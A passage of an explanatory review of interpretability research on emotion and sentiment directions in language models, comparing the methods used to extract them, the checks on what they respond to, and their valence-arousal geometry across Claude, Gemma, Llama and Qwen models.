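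A similar argument applies to removing a concept. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can predict the group better than a constant guess. In the example, projecting out δ makes the averages equal, and probe accuracy falls to 50%. Projecting out the discriminant direction instead leaves the averages 1.25 apart, and another linear probe can still classify 68% of the texts correctly. A follow-up post for EleutherAI extends the optimality result from adding a binary concept to erasing it.

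### Agreement in GPT-2 small

These differences between methods would matter little if real activations gave nearly the same direction every time. Tigges and colleagues compared five methods for sentiment, using the adjectives in their templated movie reviews. Besides the mean difference, logistic regression and the first principal component, they used two others:

- K-means divides the activations into two clusters without labels and subtracts one cluster's center from the other's. If the clusters match the labels, the result is the mean difference.
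- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction on the model's output. It repeatedly applies directional patching between reviews, and adjusts the direction until this has as much effect as possible on whether the model predicts a positive or a negative word.

DAS is the only one of the five that takes the later layers into account. It needs a task with known answers, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. These are the cosine similarities between the directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers:

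| | DAS | K-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Principal component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 0.73 | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | | | |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | | |
| Principal component | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five directions are noisy approximations of a single direction. The 0.87 similarity between the mean-difference and DAS directions is the more impressive figure, because DAS doesn't compare average activations. It suggests that the direction separating positive from negative adjectives is close to one the model uses.

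The 0.99 similarity between the mean-difference and logistic regression directions may partly reflect how logistic regression works. If training starts with all weights at zero and the groups are the same size, the first step points exactly along the mean difference. A strong penalty on large weights, which researchers often add to prevent overfitting, keeps the final direction close to that of the first step. Close agreement is especially likely with a few dozen adjectives in 768 dimensions, where many directions separate the groups perfectly.

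Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still give different results. They are about 8 degrees apart, so each has a small component perpendicular to the other. If activations vary a lot along that component, the two directions can differ in which tokens have the most extreme projections. When GPT-4 classified the sentiment of the web-text tokens with the most extreme projections, its labels agreed with the logistic regression direction 89% of the time and with the mean-difference direction 80% of the time.

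### Larger models and more emotions

Logistic regression and the mean difference do not always give nearly identical directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions from the two methods differed up to sixfold in their effect on the model's answers, which would hardly be possible if their cosine similarity were 0.99. The utility comparison by Zou and colleagues also suggests that the methods can disagree, since the logistic regression direction classified best but barely steered the model. However, the gap between the methods was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 13B one, so disagreement does not simply increase with model size. GPT-2's adjectives were also an unusually easy case, because the stimuli were single words in a fixed template and the activations came from the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the embeddings.

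With several emotions, the methods can disagree even when the texts have no confounds. Suppose the first coordinate represents unpleasantness and the second represents threat. Fear averages (1, 1), anger (1, 0) and joy (−1, 0). Each emotion has the same number of texts, and each coordinate has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The average of anger and joy is (0, 0), so the mean difference between fear and the other emotions is (1, 1).

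A linear discriminant fitted to separate fear from the other two emotions has a direction of about (0.13, 0.99), with a cosine of 0.79 with the mean difference. Anger and joy differ greatly in unpleasantness, so the discriminant treats unpleasantness as noisy and gives threat far more weight. The average angry text scores half as high as the average frightened one on the mean-difference direction (0.71 against 1.41), but only about a ninth as high on the discriminant (0.13 against 1.12).

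The discriminant is better for telling whether a text expresses fear or anger, while the mean difference better describes how fearful texts differ from the rest, because it includes the unpleasantness of fear. A researcher who steers with the discriminant adds threat with almost no unpleasantness, so the model might write something closer to an exciting chase than to a frightened narrator's account.

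## Checking what the direction responds to

A fear direction gets its name from the labels on the texts used to compute it. To find out what it responds to, researchers project the model's activations on other texts onto the direction and see which texts score high. The table lists four such checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
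| Tokens the vector promotes | The vector is noise | It represents words rather than an emotion |
| Strongest examples in unseen text | It fits only the texts it came from | It responds to emotion words, or to one stereotyped form of the emotion |
| Situations that name no emotion | It responds only to emotion words | It responds to other words that go with the emotion |
| Prompts that differ only in a number | It responds only to vocabulary | It responds to large numbers, or to danger rather than fear |

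### Promoted tokens and unseen text

The easiest check needs no new text. Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the logit of token y by v·γ(y), where γ(y) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Sorting the vocabulary by this product shows which tokens v promotes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The desperate vector promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", the sad vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the surprised vector promoted 震, a character in the Chinese word for "shocked".

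Noise would not produce such lists. But the vectors come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the calculation skips every later layer. It also can't distinguish a vector for sadness from a vector for words associated with sadness.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the check on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with 171 emotions. For 57 of them, the emotion's name was among the 20 tokens that its vector promoted most. Hong first counted only 9, because the program searched for the names without the leading space that many tokens include. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so chance would produce far fewer than 57 matches. The test is also strict, since a sad vector that promoted "grief" and "tears" but not "sad" would fail it. Claude's sad vector doesn't have "sad" among its top five tokens.

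Strong projections on unseen text are better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on large public collections of documents and chat logs and found that the passages with the highest projections illustrated the right emotions. In the original stories, projections were also highest where the story conveyed the emotion. A vector for a general property of the stories, such as their style, would presumably respond more evenly across each story. The paper gives examples but no accuracy figure.

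Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment directions on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They projected activations from GPT-2 small's first layer onto each direction and treated the top 0.1% of tokens as positive and the bottom 0.1% as negative. GPT-4 then labeled sampled tokens as positive, neutral or negative after seeing about 20 tokens of context. Measured against these labels, accuracy was 80% for the mean difference, 89% for logistic regression, and between 78% and 86% for the other three methods. A person gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check.

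The 80% applies only to the extremes. Suppose a million tokens include 50,000 negative ones. The bottom 0.1% contains 1,000 tokens, so even if 800 of them are negative, those are only 1.6% of all the negative tokens. Tigges and colleagues also sampled tokens from the whole range of projections, and neutral words filled the wide middle. A moderately negative projection in this layer is therefore weak evidence that a word is negative. Tigges and colleagues interpret the neutral middle as a sign of superposition, in which unrelated features interfere with the direction.

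The highest projections can also come from one narrow form of an emotion. Hollowell found that Gemma's fear vectors responded mostly to descriptions of racing hearts. Unseen text is a better test if it is very different from the original texts. For example, Tigges and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from 60 English adjectives and applied it to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. In the middle layers of a Pythia model, the projections looked right, although nobody scored them. Because the passage was in French, the direction can't have relied on the English words themselves.

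### Situations that name no emotion

To test whether the emotion vectors respond to more than emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages to Claude that each suggest a different emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment while the user's phone is running out of power. They measured the cosine similarity between the 12 emotion vectors and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion was generally more similar to the activation than the others were.

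Hong reports that for Llama, the intended emotion ranked first in 9 of 12 situations, where guessing would get about one right. Its average rank was 1.33, so in the other three situations it must have ranked second twice and third once.

This test doesn't rule out the rest of the vocabulary as an explanation. Hollowell's averages of context-free embeddings had already reproduced part of Gemma's map of emotions from stories without emotion words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such averages can identify the emotion of a single story. The study represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, such as GloVe, which are also context-free. It ignored word order and computed emotion directions in much the same way as the Claude study.

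Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the 709 stories about 12 emotions, under the same instruction never to name the emotion. On new topics, the static directions identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, depending on the set of word vectors, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Barenholtz also made directions from the vectors for the emotions' names alone, and these identified the right emotion for 28% to 33% of the stories.

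The GoEmotions comments from Reddit gave a similar result. With static word vectors, the average AUROC across 27 emotions was between 0.79 and 0.82. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the average fell by only about 0.01.

A ban on emotion words is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it seems. The same explanation could apply to the 12 messages to Claude, some of which mention feelings openly. For example, the message for guilt includes "I feel terrible" and the one for love mentions feeling grateful. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models do nothing more than this, and the results don't imply it. The original stories were unavailable, so the study couldn't measure how much better Claude would do on the same material. It does provide a baseline that a model should beat before anyone claims it reads emotions from a situation.

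### Changing only the dose

Averaged word vectors are little help in telling apart two prompts with almost the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. As the dose increased, similarity with the "afraid" vector rose and similarity with the "calm" vector fell. Barenholtz considers graded prompts like these, along with steering, the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

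The changes were small in absolute terms. According to Hong, the cosine similarities in the original study range from about −0.08 to 0.08, so each emotion direction accounts for less than 1% of the activation's squared length. This is expected because the activation at that token also has to represent what the user asked and how the reply should begin.

Hong tested six templates on Llama with four emotions each (afraid, happy, sad and calm). In 19 of the 24 combinations, the projection changed in the expected direction as the number increased. In 20, the rank correlation with the number had an absolute value above 0.7. Since five combinations had the wrong sign and only four had a weak correlation, at least one had a strong correlation in the wrong direction. The 24 results also aren't independent, because a prompt that raises fear will often lower calm. The replication supports the effect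 in a second model, but the counts of 19 and 20 understate the exceptions.

A projection that rises with the dose might only reflect a response to large numbers, so a convincing set of templates should include some in which a larger number is good news. Separating fear from danger is harder. In another prompt from the Claude study, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg raised the projection on the terrified vector, even though the user is cheerful in both versions. The vector could represent the danger to the user or the alarm that a suitable reply would express, but the result rules out that it represents only the emotion the user expresses.

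### Negation and the change across layers

Negation also changes a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its words in place. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", in which a negative word contributes to a positive statement. They compared the projection at the negated word in the first and tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

| Direction | Share of examples that flipped | Median size of flip |
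| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 89% | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Principal component | 78% | 44% |
| Distributed alignment search | 96% | 107% |

They measured the size of a flip relative to the average projection, so 100% presumably means that the word's projection ended up as far on the positive side as it had started on the negative side. By that measure, negation usually shifted the projection onto the mean-difference direction the right way, but less than halfway to a full reversal. A partial shift may be correct, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "excellent". With only 27 examples, the gap between 89% and 96% is two sentences.

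Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's activations on messages in which users said they were feeling an emotion with those in which users said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers gave a similar positive projection in both cases. By the late layers, the projection for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero, whereas in GPT-2 negation reversed the sentiment projection. This difference makes sense because a sentiment direction runs from negative to positive text, but someone who isn't sad may be happy, angry or bored.

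In both models, then, early layers mostly reflect the current word, while later layers mostly reflect its meaning in context. The two versions of the anniversary message show the same shift. In the early layers, they differ most at the one word that changes, "good" or "hard". In the late layers, the difference within the shared sentence is largest at "throwing", then stays small until it becomes large again at the colon before the reply.

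The request for more Tylenol followed the same pattern. At the digit that separates 1,000 from 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference in the projection onto the "terrified" direction. The difference grew in later layers, which can combine the digit with "mg" and "Tylenol" by attending to nearby tokens, and it was largest just before the reply.

Pronouns provide a cleaner case, because a word like "her" has no emotional content of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers to both people again. Where that sentence referred to one person, the projection for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the projection for the other person's emotion stayed low. Both emotions had appeared earlier in the text, so a general emotional tone couldn't explain this difference,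 and the model has to connect each emotion with the right person.

A researcher who reports that a direction "reads fear" has to specify the layer. A direction from an early layer may detect frightening words, but it will respond to "I'm not scared" as if it expressed fear, and it will miss most of the danger in taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol.

### Whose emotion the direction reads

A conversation has at least two people whose emotions might matter, and their emotions are hard to separate in many of the prompts above. For example, a user who shares good news is happy, and a suitable reply sounds happy too. One hint that the vectors respond to the reply is that the loving vector was active at the colon in all 12 situations, including the one about a coworker who steals credit.

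Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that would normally get a reply in a different tone from the message itself. For example, one user complains that Claude's last response was a waste of time, and another is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The researchers measured projections onto the emotion directions at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the two. The projection onto the "loving" direction was higher at the colon for every message.

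To test whether the projection at the colon predicts the projection over the reply, they let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each response and averaged the projections over them. This average had a correlation of 0.87 with the projection at the colon and 0.59 with the projection at the end of the user's message, which correspond to about 76% and 35% of the variance. The colon is the same token in every prompt, so differences in its projection between prompts must come from what the model has computed about the conversation.

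However, eight prompts are a small sample, and part of the 0.87 correlation may reflect stable differences between the vectors. If the loving projection is nearly always high and the angry one nearly always low, both at the colon and in Claude's replies, the two sets of projections will correlate even when those at the colon do little to predict how one reply differs from another. A stricter analysis would calculate the correlation for each emotion separately, across many more prompts.

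The results so far suggest that the vectors follow whoever is speaking. To study this directly, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. For every emotion, they computed four vectors, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn supplied the activations:

| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
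| --- | --- | --- |
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. That alone is weak evidence of a separate representation, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. But the other-speaker vectors are clearly more than noise, because they are similar across the two characters and the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions is much the same as for the present-speaker vectors.

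Sofroniew and colleagues replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got very similar vectors. The model appears to represent emotions by conversational role, much as the Othello network represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The researchers found no sign of directions used only for the assistant, though they can't rule them out.

The vectors computed from stories are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied story vectors and present-speaker vectors to the 12 situations that name no emotion, the projections shared 66% of their variance on average, but much less for calm and loving. A direction computed from third-person stories is therefore a reasonable but imperfect measure of the current speaker's emotion in a chat, and a poor measure of how the listener sees that emotion.

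The other-speaker vectors may also represent how one person is likely to react to another. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector for "angry" are "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For "afraid", the closest is "valiant" (0.27), but "paranoid" and "afraid" are also among the closest. In a steering experiment, adding the present-speaker vector for fear while Claude answered "Hi, Claude." produced a plea for help. Adding the other-speaker vector for fear instead produced "You're safe" and an attempt to calm someone down.

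Some of this could come from the dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from random pairs of emotions, but it may have followed the instructions more convincingly when the pair was natural, such as an angry user and a guilty assistant. Guilt would then be more common or more vivid in replies to anger, and the vector for the other speaker's anger would partly capture that guilt. Even this bias might reflect Claude's expectations about how people react.

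### Looking for a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues explain in a summary of the study that the story-based vectors follow the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming words. When Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to reflecting the assistant's. In contrast, a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model could still have a lasting state like this along some other direction, which these vectors would miss.

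Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one with their probe for hidden emotions, a logistic regression trained on a speaker's turns in several kinds of dialogue. Each dialogue began with a description of a character's emotion, followed by the character's words, which might or might not express it. If the model maintained a representation of the character's mood at every token, the probe could use it in all of the dialogues. These are the results on the 10% of the data that they held out:

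| What the character does | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it and displays another emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |
| (Chance) | 7% |

In the neutral conversations, only the opening description had anything to do with the emotion, so the 39% presumably comes from information that attention carried forward from it. That information could be the lasting mood they were searching for. But the instructions required the descriptions to state the emotion, so it could also be just a trace of a word like "desperate", which isn't the same as a representation of a desperate speaker. Oddly, the probe did worse on openly expressed emotions than on hidden ones, which suggests that it relied partly on peculiarities of each type of dialogue.

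On natural documents, though, the passages with the highest projections on the probe had little emotional content, and even those projections were very low. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data. Few natural documents state a character's mood and then move on to something else, which makes them a demanding test. But a general representation of mood should still have produced some recognizable examples among the top passages.

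A related experiment shows how easily a researcher could mistake something else for a hidden emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues took only the dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, and computed a mean-difference vector for the hidden emotion. The vector for hidden anger promoted angry words through the unembedding, but in other texts it responded to people who said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they had reason to be upset. Adding the equivalent vector for fear made a threatened man insist that he wasn't afraid of anything.

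Emotion deflection vectors seem to represent not expressing an expected emotion. When users insulted Claude, the anger deflection vector was active during its calm replies, while the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice, Claude's replies didn't suppress the negative emotion, and the deflection vector stayed inactive. This interpretation has gaps. The vectors for positive emotions are harder to make sense of, and some of the vectors also respond to warm praise, which nobody has explained.

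Sofroniew and colleagues infer from these failures that if Claude has a lasting representation of a character's emotion, it is probably either non-linear or stored in a form that attention can retrieve when needed. An attention head computes a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how much weight a later token gives to the earlier one, and the value determines what information the later token receives. A description of Cameron as desperate could therefore affect Cameron's reply many sentences later, even if no token in between had a high projection on the desperate vector.

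The texts about two people give the second possibility some support, because each person's emotion reappeared in the later layers when the text mentioned that person again. The only evidence for a non-linear state is that one linear probe, trained on one set of artificial dialogues, didn't find a linear state. Better data might still reveal one.

If attention retrieves the emotion each time, Claude can keep a steady tone over a long conversation without a constant signal, because every reply can draw on the same earlier messages. The projection at one neutral token would then be a poor test of whether an upsetting message still affects Claude. A researcher would have to test whether later replies change when that message is removed or attention to it is blocked.

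## How emotion directions are arranged by valence and arousal

The checks so far cover one emotion vector at a time, but researchers can also look at how a set of vectors is arranged. If the vectors represent the emotions they are labeled with, "joyful" should point roughly the same way as "delighted" and away from "miserable", and the full arrangement might resemble the circumplex that Russell found in people's judgments of emotion words.

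### Comparing a whole set of vectors

The simplest way to compare emotion directions is to tabulate the cosine similarity for each pair. A set of 171 emotions has 14,535 pairs, so researchers usually summarize them with principal components, treating each emotion, rather than each text, as a data point.

Suppose four emotion vectors, after their average is subtracted, are excited (3, 1), calm (3, −1), distressed (−3, 1) and gloomy (−3, −1). Excited has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with calm, −0.8 with distressed and −1 with gloomy. The variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%. To justify calling the first component valence, a researcher correlates the emotions' positions on it with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

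The components also depend on which emotions are in the list. If the list contained only "excited" and "gloomy", there would be a single component, running from gloomy at (−3, −1) to excited at (3, 1), so it would be impossible to separate valence from arousal.

### The map in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Claude, the vectors for fear and anxiety were similar, as were those for sadness and grief, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters. Joy, excitement and elation were in one cluster; sadness, grief and melancholy were in another; and anger, hostility and frustration were in a third.

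The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15% (some labels in the paper's figures give 27% and 14%). If the vectors varied equally in every available direction, each component would account for about 0.6%. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second had serene and reflective states at one end and angry or playful ones at the other.

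For the 45 of 171 emotions that had human ratings of pleasure and arousal, positions on the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the pleasure ratings, and positions on the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings. The match with arousal varies by layer, because some layers split arousal between the second and third components. But when Sofroniew and colleagues compared the cosine similarities between the emotion directions in 14 layers, they found that the overall pattern changed little from the early-middle layers onwards.

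### Fitting the axes to ratings

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the components first and compared them with ratings afterwards. Sun and colleagues instead used ratings to find the axes, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They started from their 27 GoEmotions vectors and proceeded as follows:

1. They asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers over three prompts.
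2. They subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each one and computed the principal components. A matrix Z holds the results, with one row per emotion and one column for each of the first *k* components.
3. They used ridge regression to find the weights β that best predict the valence ratings y from the emotions' positions on the components. This method minimizes ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖², where the second term penalizes large weights.
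4. They added up the component directions, each multiplied by its weight, and scaled the sum to length 1. This gave the valence axis. They found an arousal axis the same way and made the two perpendicular.
5. They projected the 27 emotion vectors onto this plane and fitted a circle to the resulting points.

In Llama, the first component alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the valence ratings, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining components raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.87. Sun and colleagues also repeated the regression with human ratings in place of the model's own, which left the valence figure at 0.97 in all three models and improved the arousal figure:

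| Model | Valence, own ratings | Arousal, own ratings | Arousal, human ratings | Circularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 2.76 |

Circularity is the average distance of the points from the circle's center, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. It is infinite for a perfect ring. For points spread evenly over a filled disc, the average distance is 2/3 of the radius and the standard deviation is √(1/18) of the radius, so the circularity is 2.83. By this measure, Llama's emotions form something like a ring, but Qwen3 14B's are no more ring-like than a filled disc. Qwen's emotions still surround the center, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief, but this is a weaker result than lying on a circle.

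### The risk of fitting 27 labels

Once their average is subtracted, 27 vectors span only 26 dimensions, so a regression on all 26 components with no penalty would reproduce any 27 numbers perfectly, including the number of letters in each emotion's name. Using fewer components only reduces the problem. On average, *k* random predictors account for *k*/26 of the variance in 27 ratings, so ten would account for 38%, a correlation of about 0.62. The ridge penalty lowers these figures by an amount that depends on λ.

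The correlations in the table are for the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used to fit the axes. This hardly matters for valence, because the first component already matched the ratings at 0.89 without any fitting. But for arousal, the regression produced the whole increase from 0.54 to 0.87. The arousal axis also seems less well determined. The axes from the model's ratings and from human ratings always had a cosine similarity above 0.90 for valence, but only above 0.65 for arousal, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees.

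Sun and colleagues then tested the axes on a new set of 44,728 English words with human ratings. They took the model's activation at the last token of each word, subtracted the mean activation and projected the result onto the two axes. At the best layers, the projections correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, explaining about 50% and 5% of the variance.

They attribute the weak arousal result to missing context, since arousal depends on the situation and a single word doesn't supply one. That is plausible, and other researchers have also found arousal harder to predict from isolated words. But an arousal axis that partly fitted noise would also give a weak result. To help separate these explanations, one could fit the axes to 26 of the 27 emotions, predict the ratings of the one left out, and repeat this for each emotion. Steering along the axes is another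 kind of test.

The size of the emotion list probably also explains why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal, although Sofroniew and colleagues did. In his replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the second component for 171 emotions correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67. When he recomputed the components for random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. With the full list and a regression on several components, he obtained 0.89 for arousal, close to the figure for Llama.

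### Replications in the Gemma 2 family

Hollowell's Gemma 2 27B was a base model, meaning that it had learned to predict text but had not gone through the further training that makes a chat assistant. He used the same method as the Claude study, with newly written stories. In Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, the comparison covers three sizes of Gemma 2, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one:

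| Model | First component | Second component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 32% | 13% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 32% | 13% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 30% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29% | 14% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 27% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
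| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

With only 45 rated emotions, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 27B base model runs from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and Claude's correlations fall within both intervals. The match is still far from chance, since none of 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings produced as strong a correlation on either axis.

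Gemma's ten clusters also matched Claude's about as well as two runs of the clustering on Gemma matched each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average agreement was 0.66 between the two models and 0.69 between runs on Gemma with different random starting points.

Even so, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. He required each axis to be consistent across layers and across lists of emotions, and arousal was consistent across neither. Its correlation with the second component was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and was reliably positive only from layer 27 of 46 onward. When he computed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal moved to the third component in all six models.

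This mismatch seems to come more from how the components are ranked than from arousal itself. In the 27B base model, the second and third components account for 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. When the variances are this close, a small change in the data can swap the components or mix them together. At layer 26, where the second component matched arousal poorly, the best combination of the second and third had a correlation of 0.71 with arousal. Researchers who look only at the second component could therefore easily conclude that a model doesn't represent arousal when arousal is actually split across two components.

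Instruction tuning had little effect on the arrangement. On average, it raised the valence correlation by 0.06 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.08, both well below the 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. This suggests that, at least in this model family, the arrangement comes from learning to predict text rather than from training as an assistant.

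The effect of model size is less clear. In the base models, the arousal correlation is 0.50 at 2B and 0.67 at 27B, but the 2B figure comes from layer 17, and at layer 18 it is already 0.66, so much of the difference may come from the choice of layer. The first component's share of the variance fell with size, contrary to Hollowell's prediction, while its correlation with valence stayed about the same. The larger models therefore seem to spread the differences between emotions over more directions, with the first component still corresponding to valence.

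### Opposite trends over depth

Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar valence axis in two smaller models from different developers. Across all layers and both sets of stories, the highest correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

In Apertus, the correlation appeared only in the second half of the network, where it exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early and then declined. With the stories that Apertus had written, Gemma's correlation fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

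Gemma-4-E4B seems to retain valence beyond its middle layers. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the whole arrangement of emotion vectors between layers, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Similarity never fell below 0.73 for any two layers, and there was no sudden change around layer 18. The emotions stayed in much the same arrangement, so valence had probably moved to a later component because some other difference had become larger.

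The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, with its own stories, the absolute cosine similarity between directions from different layers never exceeded 0.49. Some of this variation may be noise, since van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion and the Claude study used 1,200. Still, it is a reason to check whether a valence direction from one layer works at another before applying it there.

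### Other languages

All of these maps come from English text. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether the arrangement carries over to other languages. They started with neutral English sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main difference between the versions. They computed principal components from the activations for these sentences, then compared the results with eight collections of human-written text, including English Reddit comments, Spanish tweets, Italian YouTube comments, Hindi short stories, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

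For each emotion, they compared the average activation over the rewritten sentences with the average over the human-written texts. The mean cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model, and about as high for other languages as for English. However, activations for any two texts tend to share a large component. If that component is still in the averages, even joy in one collection and anger in the other could have a high cosine similarity, so the figures should be compared with the similarities between mismatched emotions.

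The probes are better evidence for a shared subspace. Reichman and colleagues projected the activations for the human-written texts onto the components from the rewritten sentences, and a linear probe could still identify emotions with above-chance accuracy (39% to 47% on average). However, the distances between texts carried over less well than the directions. In the tuned version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers showed severe distortion.

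Reichman and colleagues also interpreted the components differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, they called the first valence, the second dominance and the third approach or avoidance, and they found something like arousal only on the fourth. They chose these names by looking at the order of a few emotions on each component, rather than by correlating the emotions' positions with ratings. With so few emotions, several names may fit the same order. For instance, their second component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so it could almost be called valence too.

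### A circle or a V

Choi and Weber found another arrangement, which looked like a V with pleasant and unpleasant emotions along its two arms. Psychologists increasingly prefer this shape to a circle. Choi and Weber gave models GoEmotions comments to classify and measured how accurately a probe could use the activations to tell each pair of emotions apart. They then treated this accuracy as a distance and drew a two-dimensional map for each layer.

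Choi and Weber compared the maps with human valence and arousal ratings for 17 of the categories, after rotating and scaling each map to fit. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The maps may be tidier than maps of ordinary text would be, because they used only comments that the model had classified correctly, which were about 19% of the comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

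The V and the circle may be compatible. Choi and Weber included neutral text in their map, where it sits at the point of the V. Sun and colleagues used neutral text only as a baseline to subtract, and fitted the circle to the 27 emotions. Few emotion words describe nearly neutral states, so a map of them has a hole in the middle. Hollowell found only a weak V in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.24 between how extreme an emotion's valence was and its position on the arousal component.

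### What word embeddings already contain

Sofroniew and colleagues call their map of emotion vectors a sanity check. If joy had appeared next to grief, something would have been wrong with the vectors. They don't treat the map as surprising, since they expected that a simple embedding model might produce a similar one from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone.

Earlier work supports their expectation. According to Hollowell, Hollis and Westbury had already found valence, though not arousal, among the leading components of ordinary word vectors in 2016. Hollowell's own baseline, which averages Gemma's context-free token embeddings over each story, allows a direct comparison in the 27B base model:

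| Measure | Token embeddings only | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance on first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Variance on second component | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Valence correlation | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal correlation | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The variance shares are almost the same in both columns, so a first component with 26% of the variance, as in Claude, isn't evidence that the model's layers have computed anything about emotion. The layers increase the correlation for arousal much more than for valence. The other five Gemma models gave similar results, with embedding correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal.

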